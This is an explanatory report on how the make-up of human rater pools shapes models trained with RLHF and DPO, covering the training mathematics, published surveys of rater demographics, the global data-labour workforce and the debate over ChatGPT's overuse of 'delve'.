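# Who rates AI answers: the make-up of rater pools and its effect on trained models

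## How do raters' choices become a model's behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers trained further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. For part of this training, a company shows people two or more answers to the same question, asks which is better, and adjusts the model towards the kind of answer they picked. These people are called raters (many papers say annotators or labelers), and all the raters behind one dataset form its rater pool.

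A rater pool may hold a few dozen people, while millions of people use the model trained on their choices. How much the make-up of the pool matters depends on what training does with those choices, which is largely arithmetic. The proportions in the pool do not carry over into the model's behaviour.

### The training pipeline

Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web. It holds a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with full assistant training, answers in two sentences and stops. Post-training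 is everything developers do to a base model to get from the first kind of response to the second.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in three steps. First, hired contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, contractors ranked answers that OpenAI's own models had written for about 33,000 prompts. The prompts, answers and recorded choices together make a preference dataset, which the researchers used to train a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This method is called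 reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. No human had labelled anything in the third set of prompts, so raters' influence extends well beyond the comparisons they made.

Raters are asked to compare answers, rather than give marks out of ten or write more examples, because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert points out. Many projects also let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with no middle point for a tie. But the reward model's training then reduced each judgment to a win or a loss, so a rater who slightly preferred answer A counted the same as one who strongly preferred it.

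Training recipes in 2026 have more stages than this. Developers now combine preference training with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models also do much of the comparing, because a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison costs less than a cent. Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The exact mix of human and AI judgments behind their latest models is not public.

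### Turning choices into scores

A reward model has to convert a record of wins and losses into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B, r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If A scores one point higher, P is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, P is 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves P unchanged. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters pick A a fraction p of the time, the best-fitting gap is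 ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

The formula gives each answer one score and has no term for who is judging. A 66% preference for A could mean that every rater picks A about two times in three, or that about two-thirds of raters always pick A and the rest never do. The reward model fits the same gap in scores to both. You can't always tell which is true from the raw data. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but to save money they had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data mostly doesn't show disagreement over particular answers.

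The language model then learns to earn high scores, under a restraint. A reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from, and a language model free to chase the score can drift into strange text that happens to rate well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The penalty is a number β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The best possible solution to this trade-off has an exact form:

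π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula, y is an answer to a given prompt and π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives it. π₀(y) is the probability before tuning, normally that of the base model after its training on example answers. r(y) is the reward model's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The larger β is, the less the scores move the model's probabilities away from π₀.

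Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that developers can skip the separate reward model. They rearranged the formula so that an answer's score is β times the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. Substituting this score into the Bradley–Terry formula lets developers train the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This method, called DPO, is simpler to run than reinforcement learning and has the same ideal solution, so what follows applies to both.

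### A worked example

Suppose a model can give answer A or answer B to a question that divides people. In the rater pool, 70% belong to a group that chooses A nine times in ten, and the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, or 66%. The reward gap between A and B is ln(0.66/0.34), coincidentally also about 0.66.

If β is 0.1 and the starting model favours neither answer, dividing the gap by β gives about 6.63. The tuned model is then exp(6.63), or about 760, times as likely to give A as B. It gives A about 99.9% of the time, although a third of the pool's choices went to B.

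If only the make-up of the pool changes, so that the first group makes up 45% and the second 55%, pooled preference for A drops to 46%, the gap becomes −0.16, and the model gives A about 17% of the time. With the proportions reversed, it would give A 83% of the time. Replacing ten raters in every hundred therefore reverses the answer the model usually gives, even though no individual has changed their mind. A modest majority in the pool can lead to near-uniform behaviour in the model.

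Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general result for two answers in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. After tuning, an answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times p raised to the power 1/β, where p is the share of the population that prefers that answer. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. In Slocum and colleagues' example, 80% support becomes 99.9999% of responses. At β = 1, the shares in the example above would match the pool's, 66 to 34, but a β that large also keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

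*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this distortion comes from the training objective and remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model always gives the majority's answer. With the usual penalty, and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, it gives the majority's answer about 60% of the time when the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1, and about 98% of the time when β is 0.01. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear, preference collapse.

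The formula describes the end point of perfect training. Real training is imperfect and often stops early, so actual models need not be this lopsided. Stopping early weakens the effect but does not remove it, because the target itself is skewed. Sharpening is also often what developers want. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but should certainly not assert in half of its answers. Some disagreement between raters is also plain error, and following the majority filters it out. But following the majority is a problem when the minority is not mistaken and simply wants something else, and the two formulas do not distinguish this from error.

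### Where values can enter

Rating is only one of four ways people's values can enter a model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labelling tasks called for value judgments, which contractors' beliefs, culture and personal history may well have influenced.

Raters also follow guidelines, which are written instructions on what to prefer. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines for their raters and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledge that to that extent they were training the model on their own preferences. The guidelines are hard to separate completely from the rater pool, because a developer may use them to decide which raters to keep. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) includes whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected responses among the decisions a developer faces.

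Raters can choose only among the candidate answers they are shown, so the winning answer need only be better than the others. If all the candidates take the same side of a dispute, raters who favour the other side have no way to record that preference. The prompts also limit which preferences are collected, because they determine which disputes come up. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from OpenAI's customers.

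Last, the base model affects the result in two ways. First, it shapes the starting probability π₀. If the starting model in the worked example had given A only 1% of the time, the same 70/30 pool would have brought A to about 88%, not 99.9%. Second, developers usually build the reward model from a language model, whose leanings can survive the training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models trained on identical preference data but built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". Which of the four places matters most is a separate, empirical question.

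### Representative pools and diverse pools

Proposals to improve rater pools tend to use the words "representative" and "diverse", but these aims can conflict. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, review what researchers have meant by a representative sample and find several incompatible ideas. One is the miniature, in which each group has the same share of the sample as of the population. Another is coverage, nicknamed Noah's Ark, in which the sample includes every relevant group, whatever its share of the population. Below, a representative pool is a miniature of a stated population on stated traits, and a diverse pool is one with good coverage.

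A pool can match the population without giving every group a voice, and vice versa. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a random draw of 40 raters would miss it entirely about 45% of the time, and even a pool of 300 that matched the population exactly would include only six of its members. A stratified sample, with a set number of raters from each group, guarantees the group a voice, but the pool no longer matches the population.

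Whether a rater pool is representative also depends on the population it is meant to represent. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats raters as a smaller group standing in for everyone an AI system will affect. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) uses a narrower population. It recruited raters in five countries and tried to match each country's users of generative AI rather than all its residents. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) combines samples matched to census data in the United Kingdom and the United States with quotas elsewhere that give each region of the world a similar number of raters.

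Suppose the 70% and 30% groups in the worked example are shares of a whole population. A representative pool has the same shares, and the model trained on its ratings gives A 99.9% of the time. A stratified pool with equal numbers from each group chooses A exactly 50% of the time, so the reward gap is zero and the model gives A half the time. Neither model matches the population as a whole, which would choose A 66% of the time. Developers can also change the balance after collection by weighting the ratings, but they still have to decide which balance they want.

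## Who were the raters behind the best-known preference datasets?

In the worked example above, replacing ten raters in every hundred reversed the model's usual answer. Whether anything similar happened to a real model depends partly on who its raters were. Much of the public evidence comes from a few optional surveys that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google published in paper appendices between 2020 and 2022. Some cover only about 20 people, and the models they helped train are long out of date.

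### OpenAI's contractors

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early OpenAI project that used human comparisons to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. OpenAI found its raters through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling companies Scale and Lionbridge. Twenty-one of them answered a survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 62% were women, and two-thirds were under 40. The researchers argued that where people might disagree about what a model should do, its raters should include people from the groups it will affect.

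Two years later, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. For legal reasons it could not choose them by demographic group, so it used a screening test and accepted whatever mix resulted. Nineteen of them answered a voluntary, anonymous survey from Ouyang and colleagues.

| Trait | InstructGPT survey answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male 50%, female 44%, nonbinary or other 6% |
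| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Ethnicity (more than one answer possible) | Southeast Asian 53%, White 32%, Latinx 16%, Black 11%, East Asian 5% |
| Age | 18–24: 26%; 25–34: 47%; 35–44: 11%; 45–54: 11%; 55–64: 5% |
| Highest education | High school 11%, undergraduate degree 53%, master's degree 37% |

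Each 5% here is one person. The percentages for gender and nationality fit 18 answers better than 19, so one person probably skipped those questions. Ouyang and colleagues summarize the group as mostly from the US or Southeast Asia, which leaves out Bangladesh, although it tied with the Philippines as the most common nationality. The ethnicity question may have caused this omission. Ten people chose "Southeast Asian", but the only Southeast Asian nationality in the results is Filipino, with four people. The results list no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi and Indian raters probably picked the nearest label.

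A bigger problem is that some raters didn't answer. Suppose the pool was exactly 40 people and three of the 18 who gave a nationality were American. Americans could then have made up anywhere from 8% of the pool, if none of the other 22 were American, to 63%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow the range. The same uncertainty applies to the apparent fall in the share of OpenAI's raters who were American, from 45% in the earlier project to 17% in this one.

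The survey results also do not include the raters' first languages. At least 96% of InstructGPT's prompts were in English, and most of the raters who answered came from countries where English is not most people's first language. They may all have been fluent, but the results do not show whether they would judge tone or politeness as native speakers do.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups of workers behind Anthropic's early preference data. About 30 "select" workers regularly received high-priority tasks. Roughly half came from Upwork and half from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A larger group of general workers, also from Mechanical Turk, mainly did red-teaming, which means trying to make a model behave badly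 so that its developers can find and fix the weakness. Twenty-eight select workers and 115 general workers answered a survey.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that Anthropic used 324 US-based workers for the red-teaming, and that 115 of them, about 35%, completed the survey. Their answers match those of the general workers almost exactly, so the two papers evidently describe the same survey.

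In red-teaming conversations, workers saw two possible responses after each turn and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic deliberately did not define "harmful" because it considered the idea complex and subjective, so the reward model learned about harm from these workers' own judgments.

Anthropic's researchers compared the workers with the US census. They report that 79% of the workers were White, against 75.8% of the population, and that 66% had at least a college degree, against 32.9%. Their table gives 82% and 64% for the 115 general workers who answered, while the figures in the text match those 115 combined with the 28 select workers. By either count, the pool had about twice the national share of graduates.

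The pool looks closer to the country on ethnicity, partly because of the comparison chosen. Only one of the 115 workers gave their ethnicity as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish, while nearly one in five people in the country is Hispanic. The size of this gap is uncertain because the results count each worker under one ethnicity, whereas the census asks about Hispanic origin separately from race. Some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White".

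Surveys like these count each worker once, but a reward model learns from comparisons, and some workers supplied far more of those than others. Among the select workers, the Mechanical Turk half usually supplied 80–85% of a week's comparisons. They chose to take on more work, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed. In the red-teaming data, about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. If the busiest workers differed from the rest, even an accurate survey of the workforce is a poor guide to who produced most of the data.

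### Sparrow and LaMDA

DeepMind restricted its pool much more tightly. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) introduced Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained partly on people's preferences and partly on their judgments of whether it had broken specific rules. Every rater lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had at least an undergraduate degree. About a third had a postgraduate degree. Of the raters, 54% were women, 81% were White and 72% were under 45.

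These requirements have a practical purpose, since Sparrow's raters had to apply detailed rules to long conversations. DeepMind kept data only from people who passed at least 75% of its comprehension checks. But a degree requirement excludes a large part of any country's population, and a better response rate would not change that. Sparrow's raters also often disagreed despite their similar education and shared first language. When choosing the best of three answers, they agreed 67% of the time.

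*LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an earlier Google chatbot, reports that 86% of the volunteers who helped to collect conversations answered the survey, an unusually high response rate. A separate group of 116 people rated the safety of answers. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented, and the researchers acknowledge that the raters may not reflect the people who use the model. Anthropic instead compared its workers with the US population.

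### Politics and religion

The table below compares the five pools whose survey results are most complete. "Not reported" means the published results contain no figure for that trait.

| | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic select workers (2022) | Anthropic general workers (2022) | Sparrow (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 | Percentages only |
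| Country | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | US for the Mechanical Turk half | US | UK |
| First language | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | English |
| Age | 67% under 40 | 84% under 45 | 89% under 45 | 59% under 45 | 72% under 45 |
| Women | 62% | 44% | 46% | 52% | 54% |
| White | 43% | 32% | 68% | 82% | 81% |
| Degree | 86% | 89% | 71% | 64% | 100% (required) |
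| Politics | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Religion | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The pools differed greatly in nationality and ethnicity, so there was no typical rater in these years. But all the pools were highly educated and included few older people. None of the 28 select workers was over 54, and only two of Anthropic's 115 general workers were 65 or older.

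The rows for politics and religion are empty. This may be partly because Anthropic took some of its categories from the US census, which asks about neither. Reluctance to ask personal questions can't fully explain the gap, because Anthropic asked about sexual orientation and disability, and DeepMind asked about sexual orientation and household income. Raters' politics and religion are two of the traits most likely to matter when a model answers questions about abortion, immigration or the existence of God.

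### Volunteers and website visitors

Some well-known preference data comes from volunteers and website visitors rather than hired raters. OpenAssistant, a 2023 open-source project, asked volunteers to write and rate conversations. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. Developers use its rankings to compare models, so visitors also influence which models look successful.

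Volunteers and website visitors select themselves. An employer that wants more older raters can recruit them, but an open website gets whoever has heard of it and finds comparing chatbots interesting. Surveying these visitors is also harder, because those who answer a questionnaire have selected themselves twice, first by visiting and then by answering. Collecting a very large number of votes gives a more precise estimate of the visitors' average preference, but it doesn't make the visitors more representative of other people.

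The surveys of 2020 to 2022 are equally weak evidence of who rates answers for the leading models of 2026. InstructGPT's pool already differed considerably from the one OpenAI had surveyed two years earlier. AI models also now do much of the comparing, so a survey of the human raters would describe only part of what shapes the preference data.

### How often do researchers report who their raters were?

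The company papers are better documented than most research. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, drawn from leading conferences and a journal in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The papers contain 2,667 annotation tasks, each with people labelling, rating or writing text under one set of instructions. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to record which details each paper gave. On 72 tasks that people had also coded, the model matched the agreed answers 80% of the time, about as often as two human coders matched each other.

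For 90% of tasks, papers gave the raters' general source, such as a crowdsourcing site or the authors' own team. They reported personal traits much less often. By the researchers' counts, added across the whole period, papers reported raters' gender for 165 of the 2,667 tasks (6%), age for 144 (5%) and country of origin for 60 (2%). They reported country of residence for 371 tasks (14%) and language proficiency for 24%. They reported raters' politics for only 15 tasks (0.6%). The audit did not check whether papers reported raters' religion.

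Education seems to be an exception, at 1,064 tasks (40%), mostly because the audit counted education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. Papers did so for 855 of these tasks, and gave the education of non-expert raters for only about 8% of all tasks.

The figure for politics is also less certain than it looks. None of the 72 hand-coded tasks reported raters' politics, so Kunilovskaya and colleagues could not test whether the model would detect such reports. It may have missed a few, but the true rate would reach 5% only if it had missed more than a hundred.

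Reporting on raters has improved from a very low base. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks with reported rater ages rose from 0.8% to 7.3%, and the share with reported gender rose from 1.0% to 8.3%. In 2022 the field's main professional body introduced a checklist with questions for authors about their raters. The audit found no clear jump in overall reporting afterwards, and the improvement already under way slowed.

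*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that the researchers did not collect demographic information about their raters. It instead gives 2018 figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole, where 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. Those figures are a poor substitute, because the make-up of a pool also depends on which workers a project admits and which of them accept the task. Anthropic, for example, recruited mainly from Mechanical Turk, but all of its red-teamers were in the United States.

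The audit is limited as evidence about preference datasets because it covers academic papers, and only about 13% of the tasks involved comparing or ranking items. The researchers also found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator" and "human evaluation". Papers that mention their raters there may describe them better than other papers do, so the true reporting rates could be even lower.

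### What a missing column prevents anyone from concluding

Suppose the 66% preference for answer A in the worked example concerns a political question, and the developer wants the model to reflect a country that is evenly split between two parties. The dataset does not record raters' politics. At least two explanations fit:

- The pool was unbalanced, as in the worked example, and the 70% group were supporters of one party. A balanced pool would have chosen A 50% of the time.
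- Supporters of both parties chose A 66% of the time. A balanced pool would have done the same.

With the same training settings as before, a model trained on the first country's preferences would give A half the time, and one trained on the second's would almost always give A. The developer can't tell from the ratings which is right, and collecting more ratings from the same pool would not help. The developer also can't correct the balance afterwards by giving some raters more weight, because it doesn't know which ones.

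The gap also makes it hard to explain a finished model's opinions. If a model trained on ratings from any of the five pools in the table leans left, the published surveys don't show whether its raters did too. Guessing raters' politics from their other traits is risky. Graduates in a country may lean one way on average, but those who do piecework online are not a random sample, and the InstructGPT raters who answered came from at least ten countries with different party systems.

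Demographic totals describe a rater pool, but to test whether groups rate differently, researchers need to link each person's traits to that person's ratings. Anthropic's red-teaming researchers state that they could not examine whether workers' demographics affected their attacks, because they collected the demographic survey anonymously. The later PRISM dataset links participants' backgrounds to their ratings.

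There are good reasons to keep raters' personal details separate from their ratings. In a pool of 40, a rater listed as Uruguayan may be identifiable, and a worker might reasonably not want an employer to hold a record of their religion or vote. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report relevant traits, including politics, but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data where it is unnecessary or unsafe. Larger pools reduce the privacy risk because a developer can publish results for broad groups without exposing anyone. With only 19 survey responses, even publishing every response alongside the ratings would have left most groups with one or two members, too few to show how the group as a whole rates answers.

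## Where do AI data workers live, and does their culture show in the models?

The company surveys that gave a head count covered only 183 people in total. Far more people prepare and check data for AI, and most of them live in poorer countries. This workforce seems a likely source of any cultural traces that raters leave in a model, but where data workers live is only a rough guide to who rates, because many of them never compare two chatbot answers.

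### Data work is not all rating

Reports on data workers often group together at least three jobs. Labellers mark up material for a computer to learn from, such as by outlining pedestrians in photographs for self-driving cars. Content moderators decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, and companies can use those decisions to train automatic filters. Raters compare candidate answers, and they are the only one of the three groups whose choices go into a preference dataset.

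Much of the reporting on Africa concerns labelling and moderation. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes a Kenyan man who labelled pornographic video for eight hours a day, then worked a second job posing as a sex chatbot. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 81 workers, mostly in Kenya. Of these, 78 were content moderators and only 21 did any data labelling. Workers in different countries may also do different work for the same company. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites reports that workers in the Philippines label data for Google's self-driving cars while workers in the United States improve its Gemini models.

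Some African workers do train language models. *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, published by Tech Policy Press, draws on interviews with such workers in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya. One person may also do several kinds of work. Edwin Mwaura, a Kenyan worker in WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026), has both tagged photos and prompted chatbots.

### Where the workers live

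There is no reliable global count of data workers. Pidoux and colleagues know of no official statistics for Africa. They used company websites and workers' own knowledge to identify 17 data-work firms. Ten of these operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries. According to RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, the United States has more data workers than any other country. The great majority, however, live in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. RESET lists Brazil, India, Kenya, the Philippines, Syria and Venezuela among the countries with many data workers.

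Surveys are better evidence of who these workers are than of how many there are. In Kenya, researchers have mostly reached workers through unions and associations. Pidoux and colleagues did so, as did *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), which surveyed 134 people through a workers' messaging channel. WageIndicator worked with Kenya's Data Labelers Association to survey 57 people, whose average age was about 27 and most of whom had a bachelor's degree. The association has about 1,100 members but says it met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months, so these surveys probably reach a small and unusually organised part of the workforce.

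Latin America has larger surveys. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) draws on 1,675 responses from Spanish-speaking countries, including 220 from Argentina and 214 from Venezuela. It also uses 477 responses from Brazil. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares the Brazilians with Venezuelan workers. Both groups were young, but the Brazilians differed in that almost two-thirds were women and only about a third relied on data work alone for their income. The Brazilians came from Microworkers, a website for small online tasks. Such sites also pay people to watch videos and like posts, so some of these workers may have done little or no rating.

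Despite these differences, the workers tend to be young and well educated. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed workers from 30 countries, says in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) that labellers are generally 18 to 30 and earn little for their level of education. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) describes recent graduates doing data work in Madagascar, mostly men and often proficient in French. Egyptian firms also hire university-level workers, in some cases mostly young unmarried women. The company pools described earlier were also highly educated and included few older people. Moving rating work from Ohio to Nairobi would probably change the raters' nationality much more than their age or schooling.

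Less is known about American workers. A union, the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. They worked for large technology companies through layers of contractors and earned a median of $15 an hour. These country surveys do not cover China, so they don't show who rates answers for Chinese labs.

### What decides where the work goes

Wages are the most obvious reason. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Philippines Scale AI creating race to the bottom* reports that minimum wages in the Philippines are $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region, and that workers on the Remotasks platform often earned far less. Remotasks belongs to the labelling company Scale AI, which launched it in 2017 to build a global workforce, according to the Pulitzer Center.

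The work doesn't all go to the poorest countries, because workers also need a good internet connection and the client's language. WageIndicator attributes Kenya's role to its internet access and widespread English, while firms in Madagascar and Egypt serve clients in France. Pidoux and colleagues add that outsourcing often follows old colonial ties. A similar time zone may help in some cases, since Madagascar is only one or two hours ahead of France, but it can't be essential, because Nairobi is ten or eleven hours ahead of San Francisco.

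Economic crises also bring people into data work. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* finds that pandemic restrictions pushed people towards it in 2021, and that bad economic conditions continued to do so in Argentina and Venezuela in 2022. Some workers have emigrated. Dawn interviewed a Venezuelan woman who works for five labelling platforms from her home in Medellín, Colombia. A dataset that recorded only where raters live would count her as Colombian.

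A company can quickly change which countries its workers come from. *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (Okinyi, 2024) reports that Remotasks closed thousands of African workers' accounts in March 2024. More than 1,000 Kenyans lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with the outsourcing firm Sama, although much of that work was content moderation.

Company records of where raters live may also be wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a man with a Kenyan phone number who was offering accounts on Outlier, another Scale AI platform, that were registered in the United States, Canada and the Philippines. A developer that buys ratings from "American" raters may therefore get some from people in Kenya. It isn't clear how common this is.

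### The move to specialists

As models improve, developers need people who can tell whether an answer about chemistry or contract law is right. In 2025 Outlier advertised for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour, Dawn reports. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that rates for some specialists had reached $150 an hour by October 2026. Recruiters such as Mercor, Surge and Micro1 were hiring programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists. Many recruits had lost their jobs, could not find enough work in their own field, or had recently finished advanced degrees.

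This shift brings more raters from rich countries into the pool. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton, England, who answered an Outlier advertisement shortly before starting a PhD in literature. Techsoma, an African technology news site, reports that DataAnnotation, which advertises general AI work from $20 an hour, recruits mainly in the United States and is closed to most Nigerian applicants, a barrier unrelated to expertise.

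It makes sense to have chemists judge chemistry, but knowing contract law does not qualify someone to decide how a chatbot should discuss religion. Highly paid specialists also differ from the general public in education even more than the rater pools of 2020 to 2022 did. If developers use the same specialists for questions of fact and questions of values, the new pool may be better at judging facts but less representative on values. The American survey's $15 median suggests that lower-paid generalists still do some of this work.

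### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

The best-known claim that raters' culture shows up in a model is about the word "delve". In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham suggested on social media that the word was a sign of text written by ChatGPT. Nigerians objected. TheCable quotes one who called the word normal in Nigeria, and another, in Pulse Nigeria, said it was common in everyday speech, especially when addressing a formal gathering. The same month the Guardian journalist Alex Hern suggested that ChatGPT used the word because African workers had rated its answers and the model had learned their English.

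This is right only if ChatGPT overuses the word, human feedback causes the overuse, and the word is more common in the English of the people who actually did the rating.

ChatGPT's overuse of certain words is well established. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and found that "delves" rose nearly seventyfold between 2020 and 2024, from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. They identified 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", that had spiked without an obvious explanation and that ChatGPT-3.5 used significantly more than human authors when writing abstracts.

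There is also good evidence that post-training is involved. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the first halves of almost 10,000 abstracts to the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the post-trained model's. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9. But the post-trained model had learned from example answers and safety training as well as from preferences, so this comparison alone can't show that raters' choices caused the difference.

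The evidence on regional English is much weaker. Juzek and Ward checked their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different countries, and found that the words were not especially common in any variety of English. But most of these collections hold only about a million words, so a rare word may appear just a few times in each. A collection of web text from 20 countries, which holds about 1.9 billion words, would give a firmer answer.

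### A natural experiment with Llama

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) compares Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, before Remotasks closed to Nigerian workers, with Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, after it had closed. If Nigerians had rated answers for the first model but not the second, post-training should have pushed only Llama 2 towards Nigerian English. Chooi compared how often pairs of neighbouring words appeared in the models' answers and in collections of Nigerian and US English, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

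Post-training moved both models further from both kinds of English. Llama 2's distance from Nigerian English grew by 0.0033 and its distance from US English by 0.0066, so it became more Nigerian only in relative terms. For Llama 3.1, the increases were 0.0176 for Nigerian English and 0.0160 for US English. These differences are very small, and the Nigerian and US collections contain different kinds of writing. Post-trained Llama 2 used fewer contractions such as "it's", which fits the formal style of much Nigerian English but also formal writing from many other places.

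The counts for "delve" itself are smaller still:

| Text | Word pairs containing "delve" | All word pairs | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian English | 5 | 400,782 | 12.5 |
| US English | 22 | 7,004,385 | 3.1 |
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

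The Nigerian rate is four times the American one, as the theory predicts, but the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs. The post-trained Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters, also had the highest rate of all. Chooi thinks the numbers are too small to settle the question.

### What do raters prefer?

For their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward also tested preferences directly by showing 201 people in India pairs of abstracts, one containing several of the 21 words and one containing none. Overall, participants had no significant preference, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without these words about 58% of the time. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, an experiment run after ChatGPT became famous can't show what raters would have chosen before.

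The 2025 experiment was larger, and its participants were more like the raters the theory assumes. Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, and had them choose between two AI-written abstracts of similar length and content. One abstract used many words that Llama's post-training had made more frequent, and the other used few. After removing people who failed attention checks, rushed or rated too few pairs, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

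Training could still amplify a preference that slight. Under the formula in the first section, if the starting model favours neither version and β is 0.1, a version with 52.4% support makes up about 72% of the trained model's output. With β at 0.01, it makes up more than 99.9%.

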